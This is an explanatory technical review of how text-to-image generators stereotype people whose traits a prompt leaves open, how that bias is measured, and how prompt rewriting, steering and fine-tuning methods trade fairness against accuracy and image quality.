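# Technical debiasing methods for image generators and their tradeoffs with context and accuracy

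## How image generators fill in unstated traits, and how stereotyping is measured

An image generator, or text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 3 or Qwen-Image, produces a picture from a written prompt. The prompt "a photo of a firefighter" does not state a gender, age or skin colour, but a photographed person has all three, so the generator fills them in, and it tends to follow the stereotype. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a Bloomberg count for the keyword "judge" in which about 3% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model, showed women, compared with 34% of judges in the United States. Debiasing methods try to change that mix by rewriting the prompt, steering the image while it forms, or training the model further toward a target distribution, which is the mix of groups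 the developer has chosen.

Newer models also fill in unstated traits with stereotypes. For *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote scenes that leave a trait open and had a vision-language model rate how stereotypical each picture was, from 0 to 5. All four generators averaged above 3, and GPT Image 2, which followed the prompts almost perfectly, had the highest score at 3.49. But the researchers kept only 1,831 of 4,705 candidate scenes, the ones where Qwen-Image already leaned toward the stereotype. The result therefore shows that strong defaults survive in current models and carry over from one model to another, but not how common they are.

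### From prompt to picture

Most of these systems are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps. Before the first step, a text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, an embedding, that direct the image. Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes its encoder from CLIP, a model that learned from pairs of images and captions, and CLIP has absorbed some stereotypes of its own. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*, found that it places pictures of men closer to pictures of engineering, and pictures of women closer to caregiving. (They tested CLIP's image half, while Stable Diffusion uses the text half, so this is indirect evidence about what "firefighter" brings along with it.)

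At each denoising step the network estimates the noise in the current picture, and the sampler subtracts the estimate. In fact the network makes two estimates, one with the prompt and one without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them. This is classifier-free guidance:

$$\bar{\epsilon}_t = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s_g\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big)$$

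Here $z_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$, $c_p$ is the embedding of the prompt $p$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the noise estimate from the network with trained weights $\theta$. The guidance scale is $s_g$, and $\bar{\epsilon}_t$ is the estimate the sampler subtracts. At $s_g = 0$ the prompt has no effect, at $s_g = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary prompted estimate, and above 1 it overshoots that estimate. *PopAlign* (2024) describes the scale as controlling a tradeoff between diversity and image quality.

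The formula helps explain why. The difference in the brackets contains everything that the word "firefighter" changes about the picture, including the helmet and, if training has linked firefighters with male faces, a male face. Guidance multiplies both because the formula doesn't separate what the user asked for from what tends to come with it.

Researchers disagree about when in this process the firefighter's gender is determined. Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *OASIS Uncovers*, studied Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, which are close relatives of diffusion models. At each step they calculated how the update would differ if the prompt had said "man" rather than "woman", and measured how far the actual update pointed in that direction. In one picture of "an Iranian person", age and beard formed within three steps and gender at step 7, and little changed after step 20. *Towards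 Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) similarly reports that the prompt has most of its effect in the first few of 50 steps, while the overall shape is forming. But *LightFair* (2025), which tracks the generation of a "doctor", reports that gender is almost impossible to discern early on and that hair and facial features appear only in the later stages.

This difference probably comes partly from what each paper examined. *LightFair* describes what a viewer can see in the half-formed picture, whereas Dehdashtian and colleagues measured the direction of the push, which can be under way well before a face is visible. The papers also used different models. The timing matters for any method that steers the image midway, because a correction made after the push has finished has much more to undo.

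In many systems from 2025 and 2026, a language model first interprets or expands the prompt, following standing instructions called the system prompt, and the generator works from the result. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared four such systems, including Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, with four that have no language model, using 1,024 prompts and ten images for each. The systems with a language model matched their prompts better but were also more skewed. The two groups differ in many other ways, including training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the language model's effect.

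Their second test is better because it changes only the system prompt within the same model. They decoded the intermediate text representation of neutral prompts such as "a botanist" back into words and found gendered terms that the user never wrote. Far fewer appeared without the system prompt. The decoded text and the finished picture agreed on demographic traits 64% of the time, a real but loose link. So in these systems, gender is partly determined in the text, before there is any image.

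### Does the model exaggerate its training data?

A generator trained on skewed pictures will reproduce the skew, and it may also make it worse. Friedrich and colleagues tested whether Stable Diffusion 1.5 does so before applying their own steering method, Fair Diffusion. They collected 1.8 million pictures of people in over 150 occupations from LAION-5B, the public collection of web images used to train the model. They then generated 250 images per occupation with the prompt "A photo of the face of a [occupation]" and ran the same gender classifier on both sets. If the two skews were within four percentage points of each other, they counted the model as reflecting its training data.

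The model amplified the skew in its training data for 56% of occupations, reflected it for 22% and reduced it for 22%. For example, "teacher" was nearly balanced in the training data but skewed in the output, while "designer" was less skewed in the output than in the training data.

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, object that comparisons of this kind rely on texts that differ in detail. A test prompt gives only the job title, while training captions are much more detailed, and about 60% of those they sampled state a gender. People mention gender more often when it is unusual for the job, so 68% of the pictures of female mechanics had a caption with a gender word, compared with 30% of the pictures of male mechanics. Counting all the mechanics in the training data therefore includes many women whom the word "mechanic" alone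 would not call up.

To see how much this matters, they took 62 occupations and measured amplification as the generated images' distance from a 50% share of women, minus the training images' distance. If 25% of the training engineers are women and 10% of the generated ones are, that gives 40 − 25 = 15 points. Then they made the two sets of texts more alike, bit by bit. These are the averages for Stable Diffusion 1.4 (version 1.5 behaves much the same):

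| Comparison | Amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only the captions worded most like the prompt | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 |
| Training captions reused as the prompts | 0.68 |

Most of the apparent amplification comes from the mismatch in wording between captions and prompts, but about a third remains even with the best matching. Friedrich and colleagues picked their training pictures by similarity to the prompt rather than by searching captions, so we can't simply subtract these numbers from their 56%. But their pool presumably contains many pictures captioned "female firefighter", so the mismatch in wording may affect their result too.

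The objection is about causes, though. A user who types a bare job title still gets the more skewed picture, whatever the reason.

### Scoring a batch of images

The usual measure is a bias score. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, generate a batch of images for one prompt, work out each group's share, and average the gaps over all pairs of groups:

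$$\text{bias}(P) = \frac{1}{K(K-1)/2}\sum_{i<j}\,|\text{freq}(i)-\text{freq}(j)|$$

$P$ is the prompt, $K$ is the number of groups, and $\text{freq}(i)$ is the share of images that show group $i$. With two groups there is only one gap, so a batch with 80% men and 20% women has a bias score of |0.8 − 0.2| = 0.6. Some papers instead report a fairness score, which ranges from 0 when only one group appears to 1 when the groups are perfectly balanced. For two groups it equals 1 minus the bias score, so the same batch gets 0.4.

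Shen and colleagues measured the bias of the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 0.67 for gender, 0.42 for race and 0.21 for gender and race combined. These scores are not directly comparable because the highest possible score is 2/K, where K is the number of groups. The maximum is therefore 1 for two genders, 0.5 for their four racial groups and 0.25 for the eight combinations. Relative to these maximums, the race score is higher than the gender score.

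The score also has a floor, because even a perfectly balanced generator, where each image is a fair coin toss between a man and a woman, will rarely split a batch exactly in half. The score takes the absolute gap, so an excess of men in one batch doesn't cancel an excess of women in another. Such a generator would average about 0.10 with batches of 60 images, the number Shen and colleagues use for gender, and about 0.18 with the 20 images per prompt that Lyu and colleagues use. No debiasing method should therefore be expected to bring the average down to zero, and small differences near the floor mean little.

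Changing the mix is only useful if the picture still shows a firefighter, so papers usually add a CLIP score, which measures how close the image's embedding is to the prompt's. The score is automatic and quick to compute, but it relies on CLIP, which has the associations described above. Shen and colleagues also caution that CLIP may have biases.

These measurements depend on classifiers, software that assigns each face to a group. Lyu and colleagues labelled 6,000 generated images by hand and ran seven classifiers on them. The human annotators couldn't classify about 12% of the images, because they showed several people, nobody, or no visible face. FairFace, a widely used classifier that Friedrich and colleagues used in their audit, was right on 98.7% of the men but only 88.3% of the women. At those error rates, a generator that draws equal numbers of men and women would appear to draw 55%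 men, which would add 0.10 to its bias score before any sampling error.

Filtering out doubtful cases can make bias measurements less accurate. A CLIP detector that kept only images it labelled with at least 90% confidence discarded four fifths of the clear images and overstated one model's bias by 27%. Seshadri and colleagues apply a similar 90% cut-off to both training and generated images, so some of the error may cancel, but this has not been shown.

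These classifiers label everyone as male or female, so the scores ignore non-binary people, as most of the papers acknowledge. For race, Shen and colleagues found that classifiers were poor at distinguishing some of FairFace's categories, and they merged White, Middle Eastern and Latino Hispanic into a single group. A generator that drew only White people from that group could still get a perfect score.

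Recent work often replaces the face classifier with a vision-language model that answers questions about the picture, which lets researchers measure more kinds of traits. The results still depend on which model is used. Dai and colleagues had two models label the same Qwen-Image pictures, and one labeled 52% of them as showing the stereotype, while the other labeled 37%.

### Half and half, or like the workforce?

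Suppose women make up 25% of an occupation and a generator reproduces that share exactly. Its bias and fairness scores are both 0.5, the same as for a generator whose 75/25 split has no basis in real data. The scoring uses demographic parity as its target, under which every group appears equally often whatever the real proportions. The main alternative is proportional representation, under which groups appear as often as they do in some real population. Only 3% of the judges Stable Diffusion generates are women, which misses both targets. The choice of target matters once someone correcting a model has to decide where to stop.

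Dehdashtian and colleagues argue against parity as a measure of stereotyping. They define a stereotype as an excess over a trait's real share, and only in the stereotyped direction, so a model that draws too many women doctors is biased but not stereotyped. Their best example is the turban. By their figures, about 0.2% of Iranians wear one, and FLUX.1 put one on 38% of the Iranians it drew, but parity would require 50%. This example seems decisive against applying parity to every visible trait, but it is much weaker against parity for gender, where an even split is at least a recognisable ideal.

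One drawback of proportional targets is that someone has to supply the real figures for a particular country and year. Several of Dehdashtian and colleagues' "real-world" shares are exactly 50%, including the share of Mexicans who wear a sombrero. These figures look like placeholders rather than counts.

Few papers argue for their choice either way. In *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) surveyed work from 2022 to 2025 and called precise targets such as an even gender split "largely undefended". They also distinguished between naming a target and stating how far a model may be from it and still pass. Most papers only name a target, so any reduction in the gap can be counted as success. Smith and colleagues name just two papers as clear examples of stating a pass threshold.

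Friedrich and colleagues come close to a concrete cut-off, with a band of four percentage points either side of 50%. The survey lists their work inconsistently, once among papers that lack a concrete cut-off and once among examples that have one. A cut-off also needs to allow for chance, because with 250 images per occupation, a perfectly balanced generator would fall outside this band nearly one time in five.

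## Rewriting the prompt

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to change who appears in the picture. It doesn't require access to the model's weights or denoising steps, so it also works on commercial systems that accept only text. If the prompt is "a photo of a lawyer", a user or company can append an appeal to fairness, insert a trait ("a photo of a female lawyer"), or have a language model rewrite the prompt before the generator receives it.

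### Asking for fairness or naming a trait

In *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?*, Bansal, Yin and colleagues (2022) tested appeals on three early generators, minDALL-E, DALL-E mini and Stable Diffusion. After "a photo of a lawyer" they added "if all individuals can be a lawyer irrespective of their gender", which deliberately describes nothing a picture could show. Their diversity score works like the two-group bias score, so lower is more balanced. When CLIP was used to evaluate the images, the appeal lowered Stable Diffusion's score from 0.84 to 0.71.

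Additions that have nothing to do with gender sometimes worked better. "If compassion is the basis of morality" lowered DALL-E mini's score from 0.90 to 0.71, while the gender appeal lowered it only to 0.80. On Stable Diffusion, measurements with CLIP showed no such effect, but human annotators, who looked only at police officers and doctors, found more balance with "if honesty is the best policy" (0.53) than with the gender appeal (0.68). The samples are small, but they suggest that an appeal works partly just by altering the prompt, regardless of what it says. The wording still matters in some cases, since DALL-E mini went back to male police officers and women wearing makeup when "irrespective of their gender" was left out.

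Appeals also damaged some images. Annotators counted the images that recognisably showed a person and matched the prompt. For occupations, Stable Diffusion's average fell from 8.5 to 3. The model often drew several people in one image, and the diversity score leaves out images that annotators couldn't assign to one gender. Bansal and colleagues say they are not recommending appeals as a practical remedy.

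*FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of rewriting prompts on Stable Diffusion 3, as baselines for its own method, using 100 occupations and 12 images for each. One added an appeal such as "Please avoid gender bias." The other inserted a trait into each prompt and spread the groups evenly over the images, so half the prompts for a lawyer would name a woman and half a man.

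| Prompt | Gender fairness | CLIP score | Race fairness | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.167 | 0.785 | 0.193 | 0.785 |
| With an appeal | 0.292 | 0.755 | 0.266 | 0.761 |
| With a trait set for each image | 0.732 | 0.766 | 0.444 | 0.752 |

For gender, these fairness scores correspond to average splits of about 92 to 8, 85 to 15 and 63 to 37.

The difference is unsurprising given how a diffusion model works. Gender balance in pictures of lawyers is a property of the whole batch, but the model generates each image separately, from fresh noise and the same prompt embedding, with no record of the others. Training captions do, however, link the word "female" to visible features, which guidance then exaggerates along with the rest of the prompt.

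Even so, 0.732 is well short of the 1 that an even assignment should give. Presumably some pictures didn't reflect the inserted word and the face classifier got others wrong, but the paper doesn't separate the two. With only 12 images, choosing the word for each by coin toss would by itself lower the expected score to about 0.77.

Fu and colleagues treat adding a trait such as "female" to the prompt as an upper bound rather than a competing method, because someone has to design a prompt for every image. That objection seems weak, since a short script can add the word to half the prompts. Deciding which prompts should get it is harder. In the same paper, this baseline added women when the prompt was "a middle ages blacksmith".

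Inserting a trait can also strengthen stereotypes about traits the prompt leaves unspecified. Park and colleagues found that "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair. The inserted trait can also spread to other people in the scene. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a test prompt with a woman playing the violin beside a male guitarist. When the prompt specified an Asian guitarist, the violinist tended to become Asian too, although "African" had no such effect.

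### Keeping count over a series

*DebiasPI* (Bonna, Huang and colleagues, 2024) prompts DALL-E 3 in a loop to adjust the mix of people in a set of images as they are generated. A newsroom that needs 50 pictures could set a target of 25 women and 25 men, which the program sends to the model with the text to illustrate. The model chooses a trait from the list, draws the person and outputs its choice. The program then subtracts one from that trait's count, using either the model's output or a separate classifier that examines the image. Once a count reaches zero, later prompts exclude that trait, and the loop ends when every count is zero.

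One study tested DALL-E 3 on 200 invented headlines about career success, such as "From School Janitor to Esteemed School Superintendent". With no intervention, 98.5% of the people in the images were men. Giving the model a list of genders to choose from lowered that to 71%, and asking for a 50/50 split lowered it to 56%. In 200 flips, a fair coin would land at least that far from an even split about one time in ten, so the request alone came close to balancing gender. It worked less well for race, as Southeast Asian, Indigenous and Pacific Islander people remained rare despite a request for nine equal groups.

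With counting, a run of 50 images gave five or six for each of the nine groups. If the program relies on the model's own report, this match is partly guaranteed and only shows that the labels came out right. A run with a target of 90% women is better evidence, because an external classifier confirmed 45 women and 5 men.

The loop balanced the nine race labels, but the skin tones in the pictures were all medium brown. DALL-E 3 also failed to produce the four palest of the ten shades on the Monk scale, a standard set of skin-tone swatches, even when the target was heavily weighted toward light skin.

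A picture with a correct label can still show a stereotyped story. In an earlier experiment with lists of traits, DALL-E 3 split 93 of 200 pictures into two panels showing a person before and after success. In 14 of these, the person's skin tone changed between the panels, always from darker to lighter.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI's 2022 announcement *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* described a new technique that the company applied "at the system level" when a prompt such as "firefighter" specified no race or gender. It reported that with the technique, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds, but it did not explain how the technique worked.

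The idea that OpenAI's diversity technique altered prompts, and did so badly, came from outside the company. According to NBC News' *No quick fix*, Max Woolf, a data scientist at BuzzFeed, pointed out the same day that the updated DALL-E 2 followed his prompts less accurately than before. Other testers had the same problem and suspected the technique was the cause. That is plausible, because added words compete with the user's own, but the announcement doesn't mention adding words.

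OpenAI was much more open about DALL-E 3. ChatGPT turns the user's request into a longer prompt, and OpenAI tuned its system prompt so that ChatGPT would describe more varied people wherever the request left them open. The company had found that an early version mostly drew people who were white, young and female. (The headlines about success produced almost only men, so the direction of the skew depends heavily on what people ask for.)

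OpenAI also tested a second rewriting step. On an internal score for how well the rewritten prompts met its guidelines, the untuned system prompt got 60.8 and the tuned one 64.0. Adding a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 as a second rewriter raised this to 77.1. OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0 because a second step would have added delay and complexity. It acknowledged that rewriting may change a prompt's meaning, and that early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human traits to nonhuman things.

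DALL-E 3 still had a large skew after its release. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares it with its successor, 4o image generation, on requests such as "a doctor", with 20 images per prompt. When asked for a single person, DALL-E 3 drew 86% men and 90% white people, and for about two thirds of the prompts all 20 images showed the same gender. The successor drew 79% men and 67% white people. OpenAI doesn't say whether the 2023 instructions were still in force for this test, so the figures describe the whole product, not the effect of rewriting alone. To improve the results further, OpenAI planned to add more diverse examples to the later stages of training, which changes the model instead of the prompt.

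The addendum also includes a test on prompts where the traits of the people shown should not vary, such as "the founding fathers". The people had the expected traits 92% of the time with DALL-E 3 and 97% with 4o.

Wan and Chang (2025), in *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, found that DALL-E 3 had improved on images of one person but often reverted to gender stereotypes when a prompt asked for two people, such as a CEO and an assistant.

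OpenAI's newer system cards no longer evaluate who appears in the images or mention rewriting prompts for diversity. The *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, both concentrate on prohibited content such as sexual or violent images. OpenAI may still intervene without reporting it. Images 2.0 has a thinking mode that develops a basic prompt before drawing, so traits could still be added at that stage.

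### A new system prompt for each request

Researchers can examine that stage more closely in open models. Park and colleagues built their benchmark, CompBias, from 256 occupations at four levels of detail, for a total of 1,024 prompts. The first level names only the occupation ("a botanist"), the second adds a trait ("an Asian botanist"), and the third adds an activity, such as listening to music. For the fourth, a language model expanded the occupation into a long description. A vision-language model labelled gender, age, ethnicity and appearance in the images. The bias score ranges from 0, for an even spread over the categories, to 1, and excludes any trait stated in the prompt.

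On average, systems with a language model in front showed more skew than those without one at every level of prompt detail, and skew tended to grow as prompts became more detailed. The ranking of individual models is less certain. With GPT-4o as the judge, FLUX.1 Kontext, which has no such language model, scored 0.886, higher than the 0.859 for SANA 1.5, which has one.

The long descriptions also show that the rewriter itself can introduce stereotypes. The language model wrote "his weathered face" for the cab driver and made the credit analyst a woman in her late twenties. Every image for those prompts then started from that text.

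Removing the default system prompt cut the gendered terms in the decoded text but hardly changed the pictures. On Qwen-Image, the average bias went from 0.902 to 0.890. Most of the skew must therefore come from elsewhere, such as the language model's own associations or the image generator's training.

Their remedy, FairPro, replaces the system prompt instead of removing it. For each request, a fixed meta-instruction asks the system's own language model what stereotypes or cultural assumptions might arise under the original system prompt, and to write a new one that avoids them. The language model then processes the user's unchanged words under the new instructions, and the generator draws from the result. The aim is to keep every trait the user stated and vary only the others. These are the bias scores for plain occupations:

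| Change | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| A fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Rewriting the user's prompt instead | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

The fixed instruction made both models slightly worse, which fits the poor record of general appeals. FairPro did best but left a large skew. It reduced average bias across all four levels from 0.902 to 0.844 on Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.790 on SANA 1.5. One likely reason for the remaining skew is that FairPro is still a kind of appeal, though a well-targeted one, because the prompt calls for variety without assigning a particular gender to each image.

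The age score hardly changed on Qwen-Image, falling from 0.978 to 0.958. Part of that score is an artefact, because the target is an even spread across age groups that include children, which makes little sense for accountants and surgeons.

The losses in accuracy and speed are small. On GenEval, a test of whether images contain the right objects in the right arrangement, Qwen-Image went from 0.877 to 0.874 and SANA 1.5 from 0.785 to 0.784. Generation took 1.05 times as long on Qwen-Image and 1.23 times as long on SANA 1.5. Prompt matching dropped a little more on SANA 1.5, whose CLIP score on plain occupations fell from 0.275 to 0.262.

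None of these numbers directly measures whether FairPro keeps the traits a user states. The bias score leaves out stated traits, so it would not register a "female data engineer" who came out male, and GenEval covers objects. The direct evidence is a set of example pictures, in which a "male art teacher" stays male while his ethnicity varies. The meta-instruction doesn't mention stated traits, so keeping them depends on the language model and on the user's words, which still remain in the prompt.

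A "medieval pope" has no such protection, because the prompt leaves his gender to be inferred from history. A rule that varies whatever the user left open would vary the pope's gender, unless the language model accounted for that history. Park and colleagues report no test on historical requests, and their 256 occupations are all present-day jobs, including drone operator and blockchain developer. It is therefore unknown whether FairPro would repeat Google Gemini's 2024 error of varying the race of historical figures.

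## Steering or fine-tuning the model

Rewriting a prompt changes only the words the generator receives. A developer with access to the model itself can also steer each denoising step as the image forms, or fine-tune the weights beforehand so that a plain request produces a different mix of images. Two methods from 2023, Fair Diffusion for steering and Shen and colleagues' method for fine-tuning, became the standard points of comparison. Later papers have retested both and report results that differ a lot from the originals and from each other.

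### Fair Diffusion

Fair Diffusion, the method of Friedrich and colleagues, uses a lookup table of biased concepts. If the prompt contains "firefighter", the table supplies two descriptions, "female person" and "male person". The system picks one at random and steers the image toward it and away from the other. It leaves the user's prompt unchanged.

The push is an extra term added to classifier-free guidance:

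$$\bar{\epsilon}_\theta(z_t, c_p, c_e) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s_g\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big) + \gamma(z_t, c_e)$$

Everything before $\gamma$ is ordinary guidance toward the prompt. The new term $\gamma$ depends on $c_e$, the embeddings of the two descriptions, and comes from an existing editing technique called Semantic Guidance. Leaving out that technique's finer adjustments, the term for an image that should show a woman is roughly

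$$\gamma \approx s_e\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_{\text{female}}) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_{\text{male}})\big)$$

where $s_e$ sets the strength. For a man, the sign flips. Whatever the two descriptions have in common, such as the presence of a person, mostly cancels out, so the helmet and the background should stay roughly where they were. In one example, Friedrich and colleagues generated a firefighter from the same starting noise in several ways. Adding "female" to the prompt changed the whole composition, while the steered version kept it and changed the person.

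For the main test, they again generated 250 images for each occupation in their audit, tossing a fair coin for each image. They split the occupations by whether they leaned female or male in the training data, because opposite biases cancel out and the unmodified model's overall average is already about half women. Each group's median fell within their band of 46% to 54% women.

Individual occupations still varied, partly by chance, which alone would put almost 30 of 150 perfectly balanced occupations outside the band. But a count of the occupations inside the band would have been more informative than the median, which can fall inside the band even when many occupations are well above it and as many are well below.

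An operator could use an uneven draw, such as 70/30, to aim for the proportions in a country's employment statistics instead of parity. But the draw controls only how often the system pushes in each direction, and the final mix also depends on how often the push works. Friedrich and colleagues kept the push fairly weak to avoid altering the pictures too much.

Steering also depends on using terms the model has learned. Steering with "female gender" and "gender" worked worse than with "female person" and "male person", and Stable Diffusion seemed to have learned little about how to depict "non-binary".

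The prompt "A photo of the face of a dishwasher" was a clear failure because it mostly produced the front of a kitchen appliance, so there was no gender to steer. The prompt is partly at fault, but the result also illustrates a weakness of the lookup table, which matches words regardless of their meaning in the sentence. Occupations missing from the table get no correction, as Shen and colleagues and later critics point out.

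### Fine-tuning toward a target distribution

Shen and colleagues train the correction into the model, so they don't need the table. Balance can only be measured across a batch of pictures, so their distributional alignment loss scores the whole batch and then selects which pictures should change.

Take a batch of four images to which a face classifier gives female probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, with half women as the target distribution. Imagine four coin tosses that decide how many of the four should be women. If the tosses call for two, the two images with the highest female probabilities get the target "female", because that changes the batch least. Averaging over every possible result of the tosses gives each image a target and a confidence:

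| Female probability | Chance that the target is female | Target | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15/16 | Female | 0.94 |
| 0.3 | 11/16 | Female | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 5/16 | Male | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 1/16 | Male | 0.94 |

The 0.6 image, for example, should show a woman unless all four tosses come up male. The loss then counts only the images whose confidence reaches a threshold $C$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[c^{(i)} \ge C\big]\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(h(x^{(i)}),\, y^{(i)}\big)$$

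$N$ is the number of images, $c^{(i)}$ is the confidence for image $x^{(i)}$, $y^{(i)}$ is its target, and $h$ is the classifier. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy, which is large when the classifier gives the target a low probability. For gender alone or race alone the threshold is 0.8, so the two middle images don't count toward the loss. Their targets depend mostly on chance, and enforcing them would require a nearly exact split in every batch, which even a fair generator wouldn't produce.

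In this small batch, the loss therefore doesn't turn any man into a woman. It makes the 0.6 image more clearly female, keeps the 0.1 image male, and ignores the 0.3 image, which is the obvious one to change. Shen and colleagues use a larger batch of 24 images for gender. There, the same calculation gives the ten most female-looking images a female target and the ten least female-looking images a male target, and ignores the other four. If the model draws 24 male doctors, the loss pushes ten of them toward looking female.

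Other losses preserve the rest of the image. For each training image, the original model generates a counterpart from the same noise, and a penalty increases as the two images become less similar, as measured by CLIP and by DINO, a model trained on images without captions. The penalty is strongest when the original image already shows the target gender. When the gender has to change, the penalty is a fifth as strong outside the face and a twenty-fifth as strong on the face. Another loss keeps generated faces realistic by comparing them with real photographs.

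Training on finished images was hard because the exact gradient has to pass back through every denoising step, where it explodes. In a trial with the exact gradient, the loss didn't fall at all in 1,000 iterations. Shen and colleagues made this training work by treating the noisy image at each step as fixed, which cuts the links between steps, and by weighting all steps equally. Training the main model took about 48 hours on eight A100 GPUs and changed only a small set of weights added to the text encoder.

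The training used 1,000 occupations, and the test used 50 others. Debiasing for gender alone cut Stable Diffusion 1.5's gender bias score from 0.67 (an average split of about 84/16) to 0.23 (about 62/38). Debiasing for gender and race together cut the gender score to 0.16 (about 58/42) and the race score from 0.42 to 0.09. A gender score of 0.16 is close to the roughly 0.10 that chance alone would produce. The CLIP score didn't fall.

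Unified Concept Editing (UCE) reached only 0.59. It edits the weights of the model's attention layers without this kind of training, so that listed concepts lose their association with one group. But the comparison favours Shen and colleagues' method, because they gave it 1,000 occupations and UCE the 37 from its own paper, then tested both on other occupations.

### Side effects

Correcting one trait can shift another. When Shen and colleagues debiased a model for race alone, gender bias rose slightly, from 0.67 to 0.74. When they debiased for gender and race together, the share of people classified as older (roughly 40 and up) fell from 20% to 15%. They could correct this by adding a target of 25% older people. The model then produced 24.8%, and gender and race stayed as balanced as before. Results for individual occupations were less exact. The method also requires someone to identify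 each trait in advance.

The choice of which part of the model to train affects more than the bias score. Training the image network gave a gender bias of 0.22 and training the text encoder gave 0.23, while training both gave 0.17, the best result. But pictures from the models with a retrained image network sometimes had unnatural skin, and the classifier labelled some as a different gender when the lead author could see no change. The classifier used for scoring was separate from the one used in training, so using a separate classifier doesn't fully protect against this error. Shen and colleagues recommend training either the text encoder or just five learned tokens placed before the prompt. Training only the tokens brought bias down to 0.24.

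The correction was weaker on prompts that didn't follow the training template, "a photo of the face of a [occupation], a person". On 40 occupation prompts taken from real image captions, gender bias was 0.32 and race bias 0.30. The race score had started at 0.39, so most of the race correction didn't carry over.

Shen and colleagues also tested 19 prompts that users had written for Stable Diffusion, most of them not about occupations, with six images for each. The images mostly stayed close to the originals, but some cartoons became noisier and Snoop Dogg became harder to recognise. A prompt for a painting of a "woman" still produced only women. More of them were Asian than before, but the number of Black or Indian women didn't increase. These are the lead author's impressions of a small set, but the Snoop Dogg result is still a concern because debiasing shouldn't change how a named person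 looks.

Training on several kinds of prompt at once, including sports and personal descriptions, reduced bias on all of them. It also seemed to produce more faces that blend male and female features.

### Later tests

The original results are hard to reproduce. Three papers compared methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with measures that, for two genders, all reduce to the same bias score:

- Shen and colleagues used 50 occupations that their training had left out.
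- Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, used 36 occupations that earlier work on UCE had also used.
- Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *EquiSteer*, used eight strongly stereotyped professions, with 1,000 images for each.

| Gender bias score | Original model | UCE | Fine-tuning | Fair Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.23 | – |
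| Park, Lee and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.48 | – |
| Gaintseva and colleagues | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.33 |

Fine-tuning does much worse in the two later tests, possibly because both use shorter prompts such as "a photo of a nurse". Its correction weakened a lot on prompts that didn't follow its own template. UCE does best on occupations from its own line of research, which suggests that it depends on a list too. But that can't explain why it fails in the third test, where the professions include common ones such as nurse and teacher.

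Fair Diffusion's errors in the third test went in both directions and offset each other in the average. Only 16% of nurses were men, apparently because the push was too weak to overcome the model's strong default. But 74% of pilots were women. A fair coin toss should push half the images toward men, so nearly half of those must have come out female. This is odd enough to suggest that the retest used different settings.

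In another comparison, fine-tuning did better on gender but worse on image quality. *Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026) reports figures from earlier work in which fine-tuning cut the gap between the actual and target gender mix from 0.564 to 0.050, among the best results for any method. The age gap hardly changed (0.752 to 0.746). FID, which measures how far a set of images lies from a reference set, rose from 120.1 to 161.5 (lower is better).

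On newer models, Fair Diffusion has a quality problem of its own. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRFLOW*, compared it with their steering method on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. To build FairFlow, they generated matched pairs such as a male and a female doctor from the same noise, copied the activity of one layer from one run into the other, and measured how far this moved the picture. A handful of layers had most of the effect. FairFlow learns a direction for each of these layers and adds it only early in the process. These are the results for gender:

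| Model and method | Fairness score | CLIP score | Image quality (MUSIQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3, unchanged | 0.113 | 0.707 | 0.749 |
| With Fair Diffusion | 0.648 | 0.583 | 0.484 |
| With FairFlow | 0.597 | 0.696 | 0.739 |
| FLUX.1-dev, unchanged | 0.084 | 0.712 | 0.735 |
| With Fair Diffusion | 0.244 | 0.685 | 0.740 |
| With FairFlow | 0.600 | 0.704 | 0.725 |

On Stable Diffusion 3, Fair Diffusion balances gender best. Its score of 0.648 is close to the average of about 0.69 that a generator would get by picking gender at random with equal odds for each of the six images per prompt. However, the images match their prompts much less well, and their quality score falls by about a third. On FLUX.1-dev, Fair Diffusion does little harm to prompt match or quality, but it also improves gender balance much less.

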